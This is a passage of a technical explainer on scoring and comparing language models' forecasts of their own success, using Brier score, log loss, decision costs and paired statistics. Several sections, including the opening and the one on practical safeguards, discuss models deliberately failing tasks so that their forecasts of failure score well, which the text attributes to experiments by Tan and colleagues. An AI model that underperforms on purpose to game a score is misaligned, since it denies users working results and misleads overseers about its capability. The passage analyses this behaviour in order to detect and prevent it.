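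The derivation shows which behavior earns a higher score, but not whether training will produce it. Subtracting log loss lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by at most 6 points on one mathematics dataset and to almost zero on another. On the second dataset, the unbounded rule that always rewards a better chance of success also lowered accuracy on easy problems, from 53% to 33%. All these experiments trained the models on the score, so they don't show that a model will fail on purpose just because someone grades its forecasts.

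Even the sound combination of correctness and Brier loss gives a model little reason to try hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 0 to 10% adds 0.10 to the expected reward under correctness alone, but only 0.01 under the combined reward. This may help explain why training Qwen3-4B on correctness alone cut the share of hard questions it declined to answer from 27% to 6%, while training on the combined reward cut it only to 25%.

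Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a larger loss of accuracy. They argue that accuracy and calibration conflict when an overconfident model is trained for both. Learning to prefer correct answers raises the model's average confidence, because it tends to be more confident when it is right, but calibration requires lower confidence. This is compatible with the theorem, which describes the best possible behavior, not how training approaches it.

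Their method rewards the words of the answer and the stated confidence separately, so an answer earns nothing extra for being predictably wrong. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B trained this way was as accurate as when trained on correctness alone, and 4.3% more accurate than when trained on the combined reward. Training lowered its ECE from 0.435 to 0.128.

A separate predictor may do better than the model's own stated confidence. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, trained a second model to judge the answers of a model trained only for correctness. On HotpotQA, the second model's AUROC was 0.16 higher and its Brier score 0.049 lower than those of stated confidence trained with the combined reward. They suggest that stated confidence did better in earlier comparisons because the separate predictors had trained for too long. In their test, longer training worsened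 the separate predictor's Brier score on new kinds of question from 0.184 to 0.258.

### Forecasts that influence their own outcomes

A predictor that can't choose how hard to work may still affect the outcome through its forecast. Suppose the coding agent sees a forecast before it starts and gives up sooner if the forecast is low. Each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of success by a quarter of a point, and a forecast of 0.70 leads to a 70% chance. In this example, 0.70 is the only fixed point, meaning the only forecast that is still accurate after the agent has seen it.

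The Brier score favors a different forecast. A forecast of 0.70 has an expected loss of 0.21. A forecast of 0.80 raises the chance of success to 72.5%, and its expected loss is

$$(0.80-0.725)^2+0.725\times0.275=0.205$$

The forecast is now wrong by 7.5 points, but it has made the outcome easier to predict, which more than compensates for the error.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that no strictly proper rule avoids this problem in every case. If the influence varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. They also bound the error, which for a success-or-failure forecast under the Brier score is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from one half. In the example, that is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, the 7.5 points above.

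If there are several fixed points, the rule also favors some honest forecasts over others. In one example, a newspaper's forecast of a bank run affects whether customers withdraw their money, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate. Their expected Brier losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the 10% forecast to the 90% one, even though the 90% forecast makes a bank run nine times as likely.

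For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct proper rules that make the error as small as desired if the forecast's influence on the outcome is limited. But these rules reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others, which makes them impractical for paying a person or training a model. For three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

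Other remedies change how the predictor learns or what it forecasts. If developers repeatedly retrain a predictor on recorded outcomes, as if its forecasts had not affected them, it can settle at a fixed point, where the forecast matches the chance of success it produces. In the example, a forecast of 0.80 leads to a 72.5% chance of success, a new forecast of 0.725 leads to 70.6%, and the forecasts approach 0.70. Another proposal is to have the predictor forecast what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate a yes-or-no outcome.

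These results come from proofs and simulations of idealized forecasters, whereas Tan and colleagues observed language models failing deliberately in experiments.

### Practical safeguards

The simplest protection is to keep the forecast out of the run that the grader scores. Barkan and colleagues did this in their test on short Python tasks by asking each model for its forecast in one prompt and giving it the task in another. They turned off extended reasoning to keep the model from solving the task before stating its forecast. People who might act on the forecast, such as engineers who would repair a doubtful patch, also shouldn't see it until the grader has recorded the outcome.

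A forecast made partway through a run is harder to separate from the work. The grader can instead request a forecast in a randomly chosen half of the runs and compare success rates between the two halves. With 1,000 runs in each half and a success rate near 95%, the difference has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so the test would miss small effects.

Hiding the forecast doesn't help if training has already taught the model to give up on tasks where it expects to fail. A grader should therefore report the model's success rate next to every measure of forecast quality, along with the success rate of a version trained only for correctness. PredictaBoard scores the target model and predictor together for a similar reason. Separate success rates for easy and hard tasks are also useful, because deliberate failures may occur mostly on hard tasks.

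The final test should also use a rule that wasn't used in training. Replacing the Brier score with log loss isn't enough, since both give a perfect score to a model that always fails and always forecasts failure. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used a rule that also gives credit for correct answers. For a threshold $\tau$, a correct answer scores $1-\tau$, a wrong one scores $-\tau$, and "I don't know" scores 0, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above $\tau$. They trained Qwen3-14B with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and tested it at 0.65 and 0.85.

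Reinforcement learning produced no clear gains at the new thresholds. A separately trained selector, which decides whether to show the model's answer, did better on TriviaQA. Compared with a filter based on the original model's calibrated confidence, it raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second question set, NQ-Open, it also beat the filter but scored below a system that never answers.

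## Choosing a rule and comparing two predictors

Suppose that having an engineer check a patch costs the software team 1 unit and always finds any fault, while a bad patch that reaches the product costs 20. If the forecast chance of success is $s$, merging a patch unread has an expected cost of $20(1-s)$. Checking therefore has the lower expected cost when the forecast chance of failure is above 1/20, or 5%. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which studies when language models should hand decisions to people, derives the general rule that a model should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least 1 minus the ratio of the labor cost to the error cost. That threshold is 0.95 here.

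The table shows what happens if the engineers apply this cutoff to the 1,000 tasks.

| Predictor | Patches checked | Bad patches merged | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all or none | 0 or 50 | 1.0 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 0.3 |
| C | 1,000 | 0 | 1.0 |
| D | 0 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Perfect predictor | 50 | 0 | 0.05 |

A's forecast is exactly at the cutoff, so checking everything and checking nothing lead to the same loss. All of C's forecasts fall below the cutoff. After recalibration, C's loss is 0.3, the same as B's.

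The engineers could also keep C's forecasts and move the cutoff, checking every patch with a forecast below 0.65. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* compared these two repairs at different penalties for handing an item to a person, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. Answering every item gave an average penalty of 0.306. Recalibrating the scores and using one cutoff reduced the average penalty by up to 0.028 compared with one cutoff on the original scores. So did keeping the original scores and setting a separate cutoff for each group of items.

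Neither repair helps with the constant forecasts of A and D. Discrimination limits how much a predictor can save, and calibration determines whether a fixed cutoff achieves that saving. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) illustrates how severe the limit from discrimination can be, using a model that has well-calibrated confidence but is wrong 25% of the time. Cutting its error rate to 5% means discarding more than half of its correct answers.

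### How the costs change the ranking

The best predictor for one team may be of no use to another. This table gives the cost per task when a check costs 1 and the cost of an uncaught failure varies.

| Cost of an uncaught failure | Check if the chance of failure exceeds | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 5% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
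| 50 | 2% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

B saves money compared with A only when an uncaught failure costs between 2.5 and 90 times as much as a check. Below that range, even a flagged patch isn't worth checking, and above it, every patch is worth checking. Whether C or D is cheaper also depends on the cost of a failure. D is cheaper when a failure costs 10, but more expensive when it costs 4 or 50.

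### Proper scores as averages over decisions

*A general method for comparing probability assessors* (Schervish, 1989) shows that a proper score is an average of the losses from such decisions over all possible cost ratios, and each rule weights the ratios differently.

To see how this works, let $t$ be the chance of failure above which checking pays. Scale the costs so that a needless check costs $t$ and a missed failure costs $1-t$ more than catching it would have. With the original costs, $t$ is 0.05 and the two losses are in the ratio 1 to 19. Now take a task with a forecast chance of failure $f$. If the task fails, the forecast causes a loss at every threshold above $f$, because the engineers didn't check. If the task succeeds, it causes a loss at every threshold below $f$, because they checked for nothing. Giving every threshold equal weight, the average losses are

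$$\text{failure: }\int_f^1(1-t)\,dt=\frac{(1-f)^2}{2}\qquad\qquad\text{success: }\int_0^f t\,dt=\frac{f^2}{2}$$

These are half the Brier loss. If each threshold instead has the weight $\frac{1}{t(1-t)}$, the integrals become $-\ln f$ and $-\ln(1-f)$, which is log loss. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) omits the factor of one half from the Brier result, but this doesn't affect rankings.

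The philosopher Benjamin Anders Levinstein explains that someone who doesn't yet know which decisions a probability will inform can still calculate its expected loss by averaging over the decisions it might lead to.

Whether the Brier score or log loss is the better average depends on which thresholds matter. The Brier score puts half its weight on thresholds above 50%, where a bad patch costs less than twice as much as a check. Few teams with such costs would check patches. Log loss gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times as much weight as a threshold of 50%.

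AUROC is also an average of these losses when the predictor is calibrated, a result that Flores and colleagues take from the statistician David Hand. However, the predictor's own forecasts, rather than the engineers' costs, determine the weights. For B, 90% of the weight is on a threshold of 1.1% and 10% is on a threshold of 40%, because those are the chances of failure B gives.

These differences in weight can greatly change a ranking. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had forecast the same 21 world events. The rankings under the Brier score and log loss had a correlation of only 0.15. One forecaster who often gave extreme probabilities came third under the Brier score and last under log loss. Another came sixth under the Brier score but first under a third strictly proper rule, which puts more weight on high probabilities. With only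 21 events, luck probably explains some of these changes, but Merkle and Steyvers sensibly recommend choosing a rule to suit the people who will use the forecasts.

### When to use the actual costs

If the engineers know their costs, they can compare predictors by average cost. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argue for this kind of measure in medicine. They found that the Brier score ranked tests or models inappropriately in each of four common clinical situations.

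Medical researchers often use net benefit, which counts true alarms and subtracts false ones at an exchange rate set by the threshold. For patches, it is

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{failures caught}}{\text{tasks}}-\frac{t}{1-t}\times\frac{\text{needless checks}}{\text{tasks}}$$

At a threshold of 5%, B catches 40 failures and causes 60 needless checks, so its net benefit is 0.040 − 0.060/19, or about 0.037. Checking everything and checking nothing both have a net benefit of zero.

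A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with the two simple policies for comparison. It suits a predictor that several teams will use with different costs, because each team can look up its own threshold. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding a second curve that shows the highest net benefit recalibration could achieve. At a threshold of 5%, C's own curve is at zero and the second is at 0.037, so the engineers would know to recalibrate C rather than replace it.

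Millard and colleagues also warn against averaging net benefit over thresholds without considering the losses this implies for each kind of error. Under net benefit, catching a failure is worth the same at every threshold, and only the loss from a needless check changes. Under the Brier score, the losses from a missed failure and a needless check always have the same sum. Either assumption may be wrong for a particular group of users.

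Often a team knows only roughly how much worse a failure is than a check. Flores and colleagues propose averaging the loss over a plausible range of thresholds. The grader moves any forecast outside the range to its nearest end, computes the Brier score and subtracts the score that a perfect predictor would get after the same adjustment. The grader then divides by twice the width of the range to get the average loss. For thresholds from 1% to 10%, where a failure is between 100 and 10 times as bad as a check, the average loss is 0.038 for A, 0.013 for B, 0.052 for C and 0.047 for D. B's loss is 67% lower than A's over this range, compared with 29% lower under the ordinary Brier score.

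In Flores and colleagues' main example, restricting the range of thresholds reverses the ranking of two models. Guidelines differ on how high a woman's risk of breast cancer should be before doctors offer a preventive drug, with proposed thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues trained one model to do well around 2%. Its Brier score was much worse than an ordinary model's (0.0415 compared with 0.0263), but it had the lowest loss within the proposed range.

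A measure tied to one threshold ignores everything about a forecast except which side of the threshold it is on. If B had forecast 0.94 for the flagged tasks and 0.96 for the rest, its cost would still have been 0.3. But if the cost of a bad patch later fell from 20 to 10, engineers using those forecasts would stop checking any patches and pay 0.5 per task, instead of the 0.2 they would pay with B's actual forecasts. A strictly proper score is therefore worth reporting as well, even when the costs are known.

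### Profits without better discrimination

Barkan and colleagues tested how forecasts affect decisions by offering coding contracts to language models. From their 1,140 Python tasks, they kept the 271 that every model in the original group had solved and the 193 that every model had failed. They built all 512 possible sequences of nine feasible or infeasible contracts, so exactly half the contracts at each position were feasible.

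With a dollar to win or lose on each contract, a model that only wanted to maximize its expected profit should have accepted whenever its chance of success was above 50%. Its expected profit per contract in dollars is

$$\tfrac12\,(\text{share of feasible contracts accepted}-\text{share of infeasible contracts accepted})$$

A model that accepts every contract or declines every contract earns nothing, while a perfect predictor earns 50 cents per contract. Otherwise, profit depends on both the acceptance rate and how well the model separates feasible from infeasible tasks. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.7 and its forecasts for the two kinds of task follow bell curves of equal width. It earns about 3 cents per contract if it accepts 95% of them and about 14 cents if it accepts half.

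Like Claude Sonnet 3.5, other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first, although their AUROC rose only slightly. Most of the gain came from accepting fewer contracts. Their acceptance rates fell much more than their forecasts, and every model still overestimated its chances at the end. These models had in effect raised the cutoff, as the engineers could do with C. A grader who looked only at AUROC and average overconfidence would have missed most of the improvement.

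Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities matched the decisions. For each level of past winnings, they found the forecast cutoff that best separated accepted from declined contracts. These cutoffs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. The models' choices were roughly consistent with their forecasts, but the forecasts were too high. All the models were somewhat risk-averse.

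The experiment used only tasks that every model had solved or every model had failed, so it left out those that only some had solved, which are probably harder to forecast. The models were also instructed to decline contracts when they weren't confident and to learn from past failures, and they might have adapted less without those instructions.

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) found a much weaker link between forecasts and decisions. Fabricated but official-looking evidence led agents to commit to answers that nobody could have known, and the agents' stated probabilities did not reveal the problem. Training on 540 artificial examples about dice and coins cut the rate of these commitments from 54% to zero in one system. If the target model decides whether to act, the grader should therefore score its decisions as well as its forecasts.

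### Comparing two predictors on the same tasks

B's Brier score on the 1,000 tasks is 0.0136 better than A's. To find out whether this could be luck, a grader can subtract one predictor's loss from the other's on each task and compute the standard error of those differences. Because both predictors forecast the same tasks, this is much more precise than computing a standard error for each score and combining them.

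| Method | A's Brier score minus B's | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate averages | 0.0136 | 0.0073 | −0.0007 to 0.0280 |
| Paired differences | 0.0136 | 0.0036 | 0.0065 to 0.0207 |

The separate averages leave open the possibility that B is no better than A, while the paired differences clearly favor B. Getting the same precision without pairing would take about four times as many tasks. The reason is visible in the difference between the two losses on one task:

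$$(s_A-y)^2-(s_B-y)^2=(s_A-s_B)(s_A+s_B-2y)$$

When two forecasts are close, this is near zero whatever the outcome. An unexpected failure hurts both predictors about equally and mostly cancels out.

Paired differences also work for costs. Using B instead of merging everything lowers the cost by an average of 0.70 per task, with a standard error of 0.12. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired differences for comparing target models too, because the same questions are hard for most models.

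Repeated attempts at each task can shrink the standard error further. If B's probabilities are the true chances of success, ten attempts per task would reduce the paired standard error from 0.0036 to about 0.0016, but more attempts would not reduce it if every task has a fixed result. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of target models and found that randomness in the answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference in accuracy that typically counts as significant falls from 11 points to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 when answers are also repeated.

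### Resampling by question family

These standard errors assume that the tasks are independent. Ten bugs in the same library, five phrasings of one question or several attempts at one task are not, because a predictor that misjudges one will often misjudge the others. Miller gives a formula that allows for this. If $d_i$ is the difference in loss on task $i$, $\bar d$ is the average difference and $n$ is the number of tasks,

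$$\text{standard error}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{\text{families}}\Big(\sum_{i\text{ in family}}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

Errors in the same direction within a family add up before squaring, so they increase the result. Miller found that the correction could triple the standard error of a model's average score, as it did on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

Error bars that are too narrow seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the true value only about 57% to 76% of the time.

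For AUROC and skill scores, which aren't simple averages over tasks, resampling is easier than a formula:

1. Group related tasks, with all their attempts, into families.
2. Draw families at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test.
3. Score both predictors on this new test and record the difference.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

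*Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* follows this procedure. Each round of its test had 648 outcomes, but they came from only nine question families, each in three languages and for two markets. In the first round, a forecast based on each question's history had a Brier score 0.053 lower than one based on each brand's history. The 95% interval for this improvement was 0.025 to 0.086, which is wide for 648 outcomes. According to the paper, resampling is only approximate with so few families.

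With few families, a simpler test may be more reliable. In an additional round 20 days later, the main forecast beat three baselines in all nine families. If the forecast and a baseline were equally good, each would be equally likely to score better in any given family. The chance that the same one would score better in all nine is $2/2^9$, or about 0.4%.

In a comparison of many predictors, some will look better by luck. With five independent comparisons and 95% intervals, the chance of at least one false finding is 23% if no predictor is better than another. Terven and colleagues planned five comparisons before their test and used a 99% interval for each to keep the overall chance at about 5%. They trained each version of their models three times from different random starting points, so they resampled the training runs along with the questions.

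### Counting failures instead of tasks

When the target model succeeds on 95% of 1,000 test tasks, the test's precision depends mostly on the 50 failures, which account for about 98% of the variance in B's AUROC. With only five failures, the standard error of that AUROC would rise from about 0.03 to about 0.1, and an AUROC of 0.87 would have a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1. Adding more successes would barely narrow that interval.

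A comparison within tasks is even more limited, because only tasks with both successes and failures count. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured how well a small agent's early confidence predicted success in a text-based game of household chores. Between tasks, the AUROC was 0.83, with an interval from 0.76 to 0.88. Within tasks, it was 0.61, with a wider interval from 0.52 to 0.70 because only 20 tasks had mixed results.

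*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends testing a medical predictor on at least 100 events, meaning cases of the outcome it predicts, and ideally 200 or more. If the events are a language model's failures, collecting 100 would take about 2,000 tasks at a success rate of 95% and 10,000 at 99%.

These are rough guides, and *External validation of clinical prediction models* finds simulation more reliable because the precision also depends on how common the event is and how widely the forecasts vary. A grader can run a simulation before the test, using artificial outcomes as in the check for whether an ECE is due to chance. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* shows why this is useful with 100 simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated model for covid-19 patients. Each test had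 100 patients and about 43 events, and the calibration curves still varied between tests.

The number of failures also limits what the engineers can conclude about the patches they leave unread. Ten of B's 900 unflagged tasks failed, a rate of 1.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 2.0%. The whole interval is below the 5% threshold. If a bad patch cost 50, the threshold would be 2%, which the interval reaches, and the engineers would want more data before relying on B. Even if none of the 900 had failed, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

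### Choosing measures for five uses

**Automatic acceptance.** If the engineers merge every patch that scores above a fixed cutoff, they should measure cost and failure rate on tasks they didn't use to choose the cutoff. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) used the same 1,000 decisions to recalibrate a model's confidence and to choose a cutoff. The error rate among accepted answers was 9.2% on those decisions, under the 10% limit, but 14.0% on new ones. Recalibration also raised some high scores to exactly 1, including scores for wrong decisions about security, so raising the cutoff could not exclude those decisions.

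**Routing.** Suppose a strong model costs 0.4 more to run than a cheap one, and a mistake costs 20. The strong model is worth using when its chance of success is more than 2 percentage points higher. If the forecasts for one of the models were 5 points too high, many tasks would go to the wrong model, even if the forecasts ranked the tasks perfectly. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) puts the costs of mistakes, delays and unanswered questions into dollars. It found that one large model often did better than a cascade, which tries a cheaper model first, even when a mistake cost only $0.10. A router should therefore have to beat the policy of always using the strongest model.

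**Ranking for review.** When engineers can read only 100 patches, the number of failures among those 100 matters more than the stated probabilities. But the most likely failures aren't always the most important to catch. A patch to the payment system with a 10% chance of a fault that causes a loss of 100 has an expected loss of 10, while a patch to a help page with a 40% chance of a fault that causes a loss of 5 has an expected loss of 2. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that reviewers can fix some kinds of error more easily than others. In its tests, ranking by risk alone and ranking by the value of a review were nearly tied at catching wrong answers when reviewers could read 20% of the answers. Ranking by value left less harm after review, although this result depends on the paper's assumptions about which errors reviewers can fix.

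The most uncertain cases may not be the best ones to review either. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) considers a system that removes harmful comments, where removing a harmless comment counts as a loss of 1 and missing a harmful one counts as a loss of 5. A comment with a 17% chance of being harmful has an expected loss of about 0.83 whether the system keeps or removes it. At 50%, the system removes the comment, with an expected loss of only 0.50. Having a person review the first comment is therefore more useful, even though the system is less sure whether the second is harmful.

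**Comparing target models.** A team choosing between coding agents should compare the total cost of each agent paired with its predictor. With a failure cost of 20, the original agent paired with predictor B costs 0.3 per task. A rival agent whose failures nobody can predict would need a 98.5% success rate to match that.

**Estimating rare failures.** Log loss is the best choice here, provided that someone rechecks every recorded failure and a sample of the recorded successes.

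| Use | Main measure | Companion | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic acceptance | Average cost at the chosen cutoff | Failure rate among accepted tasks, with an interval | Choosing the cutoff on the data used for recalibration |
| Routing | Total cost, including the cost of running each model | Brier score and average overconfidence for each model | Not comparing with always using the strongest model |
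| Ranking for review | Failures caught within the number of tasks people can review | AUROC | Treating all failures as equally costly and equally easy to fix |
| Comparing target models | Cost per task of each model with its predictor | Success rate and Brier skill score | Crediting the predictor for a more accurate target model |
| Estimating rare failures | Log loss with a clip value fixed in advance | Number of failures among the tasks rated safest, with an interval | Taking zero observed failures to mean zero risk |
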